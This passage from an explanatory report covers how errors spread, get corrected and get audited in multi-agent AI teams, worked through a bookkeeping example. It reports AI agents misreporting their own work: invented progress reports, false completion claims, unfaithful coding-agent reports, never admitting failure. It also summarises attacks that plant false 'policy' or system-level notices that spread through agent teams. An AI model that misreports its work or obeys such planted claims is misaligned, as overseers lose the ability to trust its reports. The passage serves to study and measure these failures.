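The equation itself handles the chain correctly. Suppose the first of five agents is certain to have adopted the claim and the other four have not. With the fitted values, the probability that the last agent has adopted it is 72% after four rounds and 97% after five. The claim eventually fades, as the threshold implies, but the first agent's probability takes about 140 rounds to halve. The threshold describes the very long run, and a monthly close has only a few handoffs. For a chain, a firm would do better to multiply the adoption rates at each handoff.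 Here, 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 gives the same 72%.

Xie and colleagues define their chain as one-way and report how far the error travels, but they do not discuss the fact that ρ(A) is zero for such a chain. They compare the threshold with results only for a star and a mesh. They describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### What makes an agent adopt a false claim

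In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues tested teams of three or four agents in six popular software frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. The error spread to every agent in every run in five of the frameworks, and to an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Several teams had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not stop the error.

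Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents are supposed to follow, so agents adopted it partly out of obedience. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it mostly failed to spread. It reached the final product in at most 12% of runs, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 47%. Presenting the same kind of claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator raised the figure to 85–100% in five of the frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

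A single adoption rate for an agent is not very informative, because whether the agent accepts an error can depend on how it is worded. The analyst might question a statement that a supplier's repairs count as equipment, but accept it in a note that begins "per company policy". The manager could write such a note by mistake, so a firm should test both versions even if it has no reason to fear an attack.

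How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, an error planted in the supervising agent reached every agent, while the same error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. A firm that planted errors only in a worker could get a reassuring result without learning how far a supervisor's mistake would spread.

Xie and colleagues also report that later corrections come after more accumulated error. An intervention at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of polluted work on average, and one at step 6 after 3.9. But they count the polluted rounds before the intervention, so a later intervention will nearly always score worse, whether or not agents have become harder to persuade.

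To test defences, they built a filter that splits each message into claims, checks them and returns false ones to the sender. In its strictest mode, the filter kept the error out of the final product in 94% of runs. When the filter still checked claims but could not block messages, the error stayed out in only 3.1% of runs, almost the same as the 2.2% without any filter. A firm therefore can't infer its correction rate from how often its reviewer notices errors.

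Another defence, AGrail, replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder. In one set of tests, 89.2% of the teams' final products were free of the error, but none was usable. A correction rate needs to be reported with the share of work the team finished, because output can be free of false claims when the team has delivered nothing.

### What "17 times" counts

How a team is arranged determines who checks the work before it reaches the user. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. In the independent teams, agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the results. The paper reports an error amplification of 17.2 for independent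 teams and 4.4 for centralized ones.

The figure of 17.2 is a measure of what Kim and colleagues call trace-level amplification, the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents. They estimate it by analysing the tokens in records of the runs, and a single agent scores 1. The figure can't refer to failed tasks, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be 918%.

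A separate measure for failed tasks divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. The reported ratio is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply 1.18 for independent teams, which failed on 63.0% of tasks, and 1.01 for centralized teams, which failed on 53.7%. The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 therefore does not mean that a manager prevents anywhere near three-quarters of failures.

Kim and colleagues also applied the same trace-level figure for each kind of team to all six benchmarks, so these figures can't explain why the same arrangement helps on one job and hurts on another. Centralized teams succeeded on 63.1% of financial-analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On a planning benchmark, they succeeded on 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for single agents. According to Kim and colleagues, this is because agents can research a company's revenue and costs in parallel,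 but each planning step depends on the one before.

They also report that errors fell by 22.7% on average in the three kinds of team whose agents or orchestrator check each other's work, and by 31.4% in financial analysis. This percentage is

(single agent's factual error rate − team's factual error rate) / single agent's factual error rate

If a single agent got 20 facts in 100 wrong, a 22.7% reduction would leave about 15.5 wrong. The 22.7% figure compares finished work and doesn't measure wasted computation, so a team can make fewer factual errors than a single agent and still have a trace-level amplification of 4.4. It also doesn't measure how often the team corrects errors, because it doesn't follow any false claim through the team. The team might have made fewer errors in the first place, for instance because each agent had less to read.

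The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues report numerical error rates, the type most relevant to bookkeeping, of 20.9% to 24.1% without coordination and 18.3% under central coordination. They call this a 24% reduction, which is correct for a baseline of 24.1%, but the reduction from 20.9% would be 12%.

### Predicting a team's response from its members

Planting every kind of error with every agent would take very many runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried a shortcut called REPA, which measures how each agent responds to errors and calculates the whole team's response from those measurements.

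Yu and colleagues run the same question twice, with and without a planted error. Another model compares the two versions of every agent's input and output and scores from 0 to 1 how much they differ on four kinds of error, including factual error and hallucination. Yu and colleagues use these scores to estimate how a change in earlier messages alters what an agent reads, and how a change in what it reads alters what it writes. They multiply the effects along each route through the team and add the products.

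Suppose there is only one kind of error, and planting it changes the analyst's input by 0.8. The analyst passes on 90% of that change, or 0.72, and the writer passes on half of that, or 0.36. The reviewer reads both the analyst's and the writer's work, and takes up 30% of the change in the analyst's and 50% of the change in the writer's. The predicted change in the reviewer's output is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.36, or about 0.40. The method also works for a one-way chain, because it adds up a finite number of routes.

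Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three of Alibaba's Qwen models and six team arrangements, on questions that require facts from several documents. They compared the predicted order of the conditions, from least to most affected, with the measured order, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for an exact match. REPA averaged 0.84. A direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which ignored the steps in between, averaged 0.47.

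REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the direct regression. On a wider set of ten subjects, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A firm could use the method to decide which of several team designs to test further, but it would need direct measurements to know how much damage an error does.

Yu and colleagues warn that their scores measure responses to planted errors, not the probability that a task will fail. A planted error may change a lot of text without changing the answer. The run without the planted error may also be wrong, in which case a large change could be an improvement. To estimate a failure rate, a firm would also have to know how often such errors occur in its own work.

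In the same experiments, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the planted error was in input shared between agents, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. The difference suggests that a false note in the bookkeepers' shared files would do far more damage than the same mistake in a message to the writer.

### Do errors fade or become harder to see?

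An agent is unlikely to correct an error that it can't recognise. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false facts at the start of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis and found that the errors changed form as the work passed from one agent to the next. In the bookkeepers' case, a misread invoice amount would start as a wrong number that anyone could check against the invoice. The analyst would add it to the month's repair costs, the writer would report that repair costs had risen sharply, and the reviewer would approve the sentence.

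GPT-4o, a model from 2024, detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. The share that escaped was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. A checker could therefore correct at most about 75%, 52% and 11% of errors at those handoffs, so using a single value of c in the earlier formula for the whole team would be misleading. Newer models detect more errors at the first stage. The strongest one that Singh and Pawar tested detected 87.0% there, but they project that it would detect only about 60% to 65% at the fourth.

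The study also compared running the same verification tools at the end of the pipeline with running them at every handoff. With the check at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% survived. Multiplying the three escape rates gives only 10.6%. One possible explanation for the difference is that an error that gets past a checker once is more likely to get past it again.

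Singh and Pawar recommend spending on the first handoff before the others. This makes sense for errors present at the first stage, where they planted all of theirs. But if the researcher correctly reports a loss and the writer changes it to a profit in the monthly statement, checking the researcher's figures can't catch the error. A firm should therefore plant errors at later stages too before deciding where to put its checks.

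Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields and tracked the errors that the models made themselves. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved version. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell by about a third, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

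Jamshidi and colleagues computed the hallucination score by splitting each answer into claims and measuring how closely each claim's wording matched a set of reference facts and how much it resembled known patterns of hallucination. They combined these measurements with a language model's judgment. The score is therefore different from the share of claims that are false. A true claim without a close match in the reference set can raise it, while a false claim that differs from a reference fact by a single digit may hardly affect it. If accuracy were the share of true claims, the share of false claims would have risen from 21.1% to 23.1% while the hallucination score fell.

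The two studies are compatible if later agents make errors harder to detect. The hallucination score is a kind of detector, so it would fall whether an agent corrects a false claim or just rewrites it to sound more like a reference fact. Some of the improvement may well be real, since agents that can see the original question have a chance to fix or drop a bad claim. But the drop in accuracy means a firm shouldn't count all of the improvement as correction.

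The tasks also differed. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* rewrote answers to one question, while those in *The Hallucination Snowball* turned figures into calculations and then into prose. The monthly close is more like the second task, so it is safer for the bookkeepers to assume that errors become harder to find as they approach the owner's statement.

### Planted errors and natural ones

These rates help decide whether to delegate only if the team treats planted errors roughly as it treats its own. There are reasons to expect differences in both directions.

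A planted error may be too easy to catch. If the tester changes the amount on an invoice but not on the bank statement, the mismatch reveals the error. But when the researcher agent misunderstands a contract, its summary, notes and messages will probably agree with each other. The reviewer may also run on the same model and be prone to the same misreading. A test with crude planted errors would then overestimate how often the team corrects the errors it makes itself.

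A planted error may also be more persuasive than a real one. The notice that spread to every agent in five frameworks had the authority of a system instruction, which most real bookkeeping mistakes lack. A test like this measures the worst case and would overestimate how often agents adopt an ordinary mistake.

Real faults also include more than false claims. Yu and colleagues describe ways to disturb a team that include changing an agent's inputs or outputs, the routing of messages, and an evaluator's instructions. They list MAS-FIRE, a fault-injection framework that Jia and colleagues published in 2026, as one of the studies that both use controlled faults and test ways to recover. For the bookkeepers, a tester could send the bank statement to the writer instead of the analyst, or delete a step from the reviewer's checklist. The tester can again use matched runs, counting the false claims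 in the final statements with and without the fault.

A firm can reduce the problem by replaying real errors. Suppose an outside accountant finds 80 errors in the team's trial work. The tester restores the files to the point just after each error and lets the rest of the team continue. If the team corrects 32 of the 80, its correction rate is 40%. It might correct 140 of 200 invented errors, or 70%. With a corruption rate of 2%, the long-run share of false claims would be 4.8% using the real errors and 2.8% using the invented ones. Even 4.8% could be too low, because the test replays only the errors the accountant found.

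## Auditing a sample of claims against ground truth

Testers who plant errors learn how a team handles a mistake, but not how many mistakes it makes in ordinary work. By checking a random sample of claims in the team's finished output against ground truth, a firm can estimate how many errors are left, which are the ones it would rely on if it delegated the work. It can't learn the correction rate this way, because the errors that the team fixed are no longer in the output.

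### The steps of an audit

In a year, the bookkeeping team handles about 3,600 transactions. If it makes three claims about each one (the amount, date and account) and another 1,200 in its statements, reconciliations and approvals, the year's work contains 12,000 claims. An audit has four steps:

1. List every claim, including claims that work was done, such as "I matched all 290 payments to the bank statement".
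2. Draw 300 claims from the list with a random number generator.
3. Check each one against evidence that the agents did not produce, such as the bank's own record.
4. Divide the number of false claims by 300, and calculate an interval around the result.

The list of claims to sample from should include claims about work done, because agents sometimes invent them. The AI agents that staff the start-up HurumoAI did this in progress reports to their founder. The list also provides the total number of claims, which is needed to calculate an error rate and can't be obtained from complaints alone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses incident reports only to classify causes, because nobody recorded how much work the systems did without incident.

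The third step requires the auditor to check a record outside the agent's own log. In one test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The testers forged a success message, and the agent declared the job finished without checking the order. An auditor who read only the agent's log would see that message and accept the claim, so the auditor has to look at the shop's record of the order.

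Suppose 6 of the 300 sampled claims are false. The estimated error rate is 2%, or 240 false claims in the year's books. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the books could contain about 90 to 520 false claims. At a true rate of 0.7%, a sample of this size would contain six or more false claims only 2.5% of the time, and at 4.3% it would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

If the auditor finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. With an error rate of p, the chance that n independent claims are all true is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 claims without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, which would still allow about 120 false claims in a year with 12,000 claims.

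A sample of claims can't reveal omissions, because the team makes no claim about an invoice that it never recorded. To find omissions, the auditor has to sample payments from the bank statement and look for each one in the ledger.

### Errors that come in clusters

The calculation assumes that errors in the 300 claims are independent. They may not be if the claims come from 30 reports, ten from each, because misreading one contract may lead the researcher to make several false claims in the same report. The within-report correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the claims in a report are always all true or all false. With an error rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, finding one false claim in a report raises the chance that another claim in it is false from 2% to 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 31%.

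For m claims per report, the sample is worth fewer independent claims by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 300 claims therefore carry about as much information as 300/3.7 = 81 independent ones. The estimate is still 2%, but the interval widens to roughly 0.2% to 8%. If the auditor had found no errors, the upper bound would be 3/81 = 3.7% instead of 1%.

It helps to take fewer claims from each report and cover more reports. Two claims from each of 150 reports would be worth about 231 independent claims. The auditor should also spread the sample across suppliers, because the same error can repeat across reports. For example, if the analyst's January note wrongly says that a supplier's repairs are equipment, that error can appear in every later month.

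### Rare errors with serious consequences

Suppose 120 of the 12,000 claims could do serious damage if false, such as the figures on the tax return or the bank details of a new supplier. A random sample of 300 would include about three of them. If six of the 120 were false, the sample would miss all six about 86% of the time.

The auditor could instead check all 120 serious claims and a random 180 of the other 11,880. Suppose this finds six errors among the serious claims and three among the 180 ordinary ones. Each ordinary claim in the sample represents 66 claims, so the three errors imply about 198 in the year. Adding the six serious errors gives 204, or 1.7% of all claims. Dividing the nine errors by the 300 claims checked would give 3%, which is too high because serious claims are overrepresented in the sample. The firm should also look at the two groups separately, since 5% of the claims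 that could hurt it most were false.

### When auditors make mistakes

Human auditors are fallible too, and even the experts who graded answers for APEX-Accounting sometimes disagreed. An auditor's sensitivity is the share of false claims that the auditor marks as false, and specificity is the share of true claims that the auditor marks as true. If the firm knows both, it can correct the observed error rate:

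corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an auditor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% marks 2% of claims as false, the corrected rate of false claims is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 claims, about 112 would be false, and the auditor would catch 101 of them. The auditor would also wrongly mark 99 of the 9,888 true claims as false, for a total of 200 claims marked false.

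When errors are rare, specificity matters most. If specificity were 98% in this example, the corrected error rate would be zero, because the auditor's false alarms would account for every reported error. False alarms are easy to correct, though. A second person can recheck the six claims marked as false in an afternoon, but would have to go through the other 294 to find errors the first auditor missed.

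A firm can estimate an auditor's sensitivity by corrupting some claims on purpose and counting how many the auditor catches. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests model auditors this way, using 50 claims from each report by three AI research systems. The auditors check the claims once with the research records and once with only the report, to distinguish what they learn from the evidence and what they can guess from the text.

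Two auditors working separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's errors. If she finds half of all errors, her 30 imply a total of 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Between them, the two auditors found 50 errors, so about ten remain. This estimate works only if the auditors miss errors independently. Suppose both missed another 40 errors because they relied on the same faulty summary of a contract. Their lists would look the same, but the true total would be 100. Two copies of one model make a poor pair because they tend to fail together, as Pan and colleagues also note. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one auditor concentrates on tax and the other on arithmetic, so that their lists hardly overlap.

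### Audits of AI research reports

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) audited the reports of an AI scientist of the same name. The system works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, using data-analysis and literature-search agents that share their findings, and cites code or a paper for every statement in its reports. The researchers extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to label each as supported or refuted. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They had to run their own analysis or find their own sources, so their evidence was largely independent of the agents.

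The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the intervals treat every statement as independent:

| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) | 73–94% |
| Literature review | 28 | 23 (82.1%) | 63–94% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 (57.9%) | 34–80% |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) | 70–87% |

Synthesis statements, which interpret the analyses and the literature together, were the least accurate. For the bookkeepers, an equivalent statement would be "repair costs rose because the boiler is failing". Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noted that it makes excessively strong claims. Because accuracy varies by statement type, the overall figure of 79.4% depends on the mix of types. If half the statements in a report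 were synthesis and the rest were split evenly among the other types, the same rates would give 71%. Readers are also more likely to act on an interpretation than on a single number.

The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because the statements came from only three reports. With about 34 statements per report, a within-report correlation of 0.3 would mean the whole sample gives only as much information as about nine independent statements. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce it to about 38. The company that makes Kosmos also ran the study and chose the reports as representative, not at random. The audit is decent evidence that a substantial minority of the statements were wrong, but it can't establish the rate precisely.

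A larger 2026 audit addresses some of these problems. It draws on a benchmark from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, one for each of 15 open scientific problems. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they described work the agents never did or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

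In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. Of the 211 that were results rather than settings, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, such as a standard deviation reported as a mean. Only six had no source. Because most unsupported numbers still appeared somewhere in the files, simply searching for each number accepted 87% to 95% of them in their tests. An auditor of the bookkeepers would make the same mistake by finding $2,340 in the bank record without checking that it was the payment for invoice 1187.

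Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately sampled many numbers that a software checker had already certified, so they weighted each sampled number by how many numbers it represented in the full set. After weighting, 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source, down from 89%. Going by their weighted figures, roughly a quarter to a third of all the numbers lacked support. To allow for clustering within papers, they calculated most confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single numbers.

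Their re-analysis of the judge's verdicts shows that failures cluster strongly. The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper, and 20% of its verdicts were failures. If the failures had been independent, only about three papers would have passed every criterion, but 21 did, all from three of the nine agents. A firm that relied on the average over all nine would misjudge any one of them.

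These labels show whether a number matches the agent's own records, not whether it is true. If the agent's code calculated the wrong thing and saved the result, the number in the paper still counts as traceable. Kosmos's evaluators could have caught such an error by redoing the analysis, but that takes much longer.

### Claims that the work is finished

An agent's report on its own work is often all that a manager reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports accounted for 22.6% of misalignment cases. Because this percentage is a share of misalignment cases, it doesn't measure how often reports are wrong.

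Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 real coding sessions at random and took at most one report from each, which avoided most of the clustering problem. They could judge 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37%, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 42%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them.

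This 37% is a share of reports, so it isn't comparable to the 21% of Kosmos statements that were inaccurate. If each coding report contained ten claims and errors were independent, a claim-level error rate of 4.6% would produce at least one error in 37% of reports.

In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to when challenged, 69% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent said its change would make sure certain database tables existed. The agent had made the change, but its routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out only after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

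A benchmark's final state can serve as ground truth for claims that a whole task is complete. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *CURA* (2026) covers two agents that operate a computer. *Coati* (2026) covers an agent that operates phone apps, both with and without an automatic audit of its completion claims.

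| Agents and work | Completion claims | False |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail service, eight model families (Advani) | 5,139 | 601 (11.7%) |
| Telecom service, same model families (Advani) | 3,623 | 15 (0.4%) |
| Computer use, qwen3.7-plus (*CURA*) | 331 | 64 (19.3%) |
| Computer use, UI-TARS-1.5-7B (*CURA*) | 214 | 118 (55.1%) |
| Phone apps, no audit (*Coati*) | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Phone apps, with audit (*Coati*) | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |

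The customer-service rows are based on the assumption that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and they leave out failed runs with an ambiguous ending. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may explain the very low rate. But the telecom tasks also differ from the other two sets, so the comparison doesn't prove that independent checking lowered the rate.

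The weaker computer-use agent admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, although it failed on 71 of 361 tasks. A firm that upgraded its model could therefore stop seeing admitted failures and wrongly conclude that the agent no longer failed.

Auditing every completion claim seems to have helped the phone agent, but the drop from 8.0% to 5.4% is small enough to be chance. Better evidence is that after the audit rejected 61 claims, the agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. The audit also made mistakes. When the agent had to hide six sold listings and hid only one, the audit accepted the result because the other five were further down the page. In an earlier trial, two audits timed out and the system reported the tasks as done.

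### When a model can do the checking

Checking 300 claims by hand takes days. Another model can do the job instead if its verdicts agree closely enough with those of people who have checked the same claims.

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) makes this comparison with AgentProp-Bench, a set of 2,000 tasks such as checking a calendar or a weather forecast with simulated tools. One of the researchers labelled 100 final answers as correct or incorrect. Two automatic methods then judged the same answers. String matching accepted an answer if it contained, for example, any word of more than three letters from the reference answer. The other method was a majority vote of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

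The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three judges' vote matched the human label on 75 of 100 answers. The human called 38% correct and the judges 25%, so they would have agreed on 0.38 × 0.25 + 0.62 × 0.75 = 56% by chance. This gives κ = (0.75 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.432, usually called moderate agreement. For string matching, κ was 0.049, barely better than chance. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.567, but with only 100 labels, its difference from the vote could be luck. Nearly all the labels came from one person.

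A firm deciding whether to use such judges needs to know their sensitivity and specificity, because κ doesn't show which kind of mistakes they make. The three judges rejected 56 of the 62 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 90%, but also 19 of the 38 correct ones, a specificity of 50%. If they checked 1,000 of the bookkeepers' claims, 20 of them false, at these rates they would reject 18 of the false claims and 490 of the true ones, for an apparent error rate of 51%. About 96% of the rejected claims would be true, whereas a quarter of the answers rejected in AgentProp-Bench were correct.

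The correction formula would be useless in practice, because 38 correct answers are too few to measure the judges' specificity precisely. With the measured specificity, it would bring the apparent error rate of 51% back to 2%, but if the true specificity were 55%, the same 51% would mean that 13% of the claims were false.

The judges in that test are old models, but newer ones also make serious mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human labellers. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Their rule-based checker, which compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files, accepted only seven of the 53, but it also certified only about a third of the supported numbers. On data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were supported, so the two worked better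 together than alone. The bookkeeping firm could let a script match what it can to the bank record, have a model sort the rest, and ask a person to check the doubtful claims.

A judge's grades can be consistent without being correct. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the scientific papers with Claude Opus 5.5, 12 passed on integrity, compared with six under GPT-6 Astra. Yet each judge gave the same result on at least 93% of criteria when it graded a paper again. Running either judge several times would not have revealed this difference between them.

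Access to the records doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. Advani gave five models the full transcripts of customer-service runs and asked which tasks had been completed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no model scored above 0.65, even when given the task's exact requirements. The models tended to judge a task completed if the run ended with a confident message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Yang and colleagues had much better results with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of the ways work reports go wrong. It scored about 93% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, against about 80% for the same model with a one-line instruction. The two studies used different models, data and scores, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models, but the instructions evidently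 matter.

A firm can also combine many cheap model checks with a few human ones. In prediction-powered inference, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the user accepts that the model is biased, measures the bias on a small set with human labels and subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

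error rate = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ (model's verdict − human's verdict)

Here a verdict is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", p̂ is the share of a large sample that the model labels false, and the sum covers the m claims that a person has also checked. Suppose the model labels 230 of 10,000 claims false, so p̂ is 2.3%. A person checks another 500 claims, drawn at random, and finds ten false. The model labels 11 of the same 500 false, nine correctly and two wrongly. It overcounts by 1 in 500, or 0.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.1%.

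Using the model's verdicts reduces the standard error from 0.63 points with the 500 human checks alone to about 0.38 points, as if the person had checked nearly 1,400 claims. If the model had rejected 15 true claims instead of two, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 0.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the model. Roughly, the method helps only if the model and the person disagree on fewer claims than are false. When 2% of claims are false, a model with 97% accuracy isn't good enough, because it disagrees with the person on 3% of them.

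*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers another correction and an algorithm for choosing the mix of human-checked claims to narrow the interval. With either correction, the human-checked claims have to come from the work the firm wants to delegate, because a judge's specificity on weather questions is weak evidence of its specificity on claims about depreciation.

### Claims that nobody can check

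The auditor will find no ground truth for some claims in the sample. A supplier may have lost the original invoice, or the claim may be a judgment, such as "an allowance of $4,000 for bad debts is reasonable".

Suppose 264 of the 300 sampled claims are true, six are false and 30 are impossible to check. Dropping the 30 gives an error rate of 6/270, or 2.2%, but assumes the unchecked claims are as accurate as the rest. They may well be less accurate, since an agent that invents a result leaves no evidence behind. Without that assumption, the share of false claims in the sample could be from 2% to 12%, and the firm should report that range before adding any sampling error.

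When many claims can't be verified, the range of possible error rates can be enormous. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by four AI research systems into supported, drifted (in conflict with the evidence) and unverifiable. In one comparison, InternAgent-1.5 made 16 claims about what it had implemented. None conflicted with the evidence, but all 16 were unverifiable, so the true error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The researchers' own system, Xcientist, had two unverifiable claims out of 49 and no conflicts. The paper's headline measure combines drifted and unverifiable claims, which gives 100% for InternAgent-1.5 and 4% for Xcientist. Most of Xcientist's advantage therefore comes from better records, and it isn't clear that it makes fewer mistakes.

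Counting every unverifiable claim as false would understate the agents' reliability. When the checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not certify a number, people could still trace it 57% of the time in one sample and 72% in another. It helps to record why a check failed, since a blocked check may only need a missing file. *Beyond the Text* (2026) separates claims whose check was blocked, or whose result could not be reproduced, from clear mismatches.

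A firm can reduce the problem by making the team link each claim to its evidence as it works. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measuring how many claims have such links, whether the linked evidence supports them, and how much effort an audit takes. If a link to the bank record cut the average check from ten minutes to two, the time for 300 claims would fall from 50 hours to ten. The auditor would still have to open each record, because the link only shows where to look.

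Some judgments can be checked later. By the end of the year, the firm will know more about which customers didn't pay, and can compare the losses with the $4,000 allowance. For other judgments, such as whether an ambiguous expense is deductible, it can ask two outside accountants who haven't seen the team's answer. If the accountants disagree with each other, the audit can't determine whether the team was right, and the owner should keep such decisions out of the delegated work.

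## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a task

An audit may show that 2% of the bookkeepers' claims are false, but the firm relies on whole reports and monthly closes. A team has more chances to go wrong on a long job than on a short one. To predict failures on long jobs from short test scores, the firm needs to know how quickly the chance of failure grows with length.

### From one step to a hundred

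Suppose a job has T steps, each step fails with probability ε, the failures are independent, and a single failed step ruins the job. The agent gets the first step right with probability 1 − ε, the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and all of them with probability

P(success) = (1 − ε)^T

This is the same multiplication as for five agents in series, applied to the steps of one piece of work. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a job of 100 steps only 37% of the time:

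| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete a 100-step task 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. ε should count only the errors that nobody repairs before the job ends.

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so it is often easier to measure its length in time. If a job of length t is divided into n equal slices, each with a λt/n chance of failure, the chance of success is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get thinner. Here λ is the hazard, the rate of failure at a given moment among runs that have not yet failed. In this formula the hazard is constant, so an agent that has worked for nine hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Doubling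 the length of a job squares the chance of success, for example from 70% to 49%.

The formula also links the lengths of job that an agent can complete at different success rates. Setting e^(−λt) equal to p gives t = ln(1/p)/λ, so

(length at success rate p) / (length at 50%) = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

To succeed 80% of the time, an agent would need jobs 0.32 times, or about a third, as long as those it completes half the time. For a 99% success rate, the jobs would have to be about a seventieth as long, and for 99.9%, about a seven-hundredth. An agent that completes ten-hour jobs half the time would therefore complete 3.2-hour jobs 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on jobs shorter than nine minutes.

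### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

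Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, from picking out a shell script in a list of four files (three seconds) to research-engineering projects of eight hours and a few longer jobs. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. Each agent then tried each task about eight times. To turn the results into a horizon, they fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of length, which amounts to

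P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

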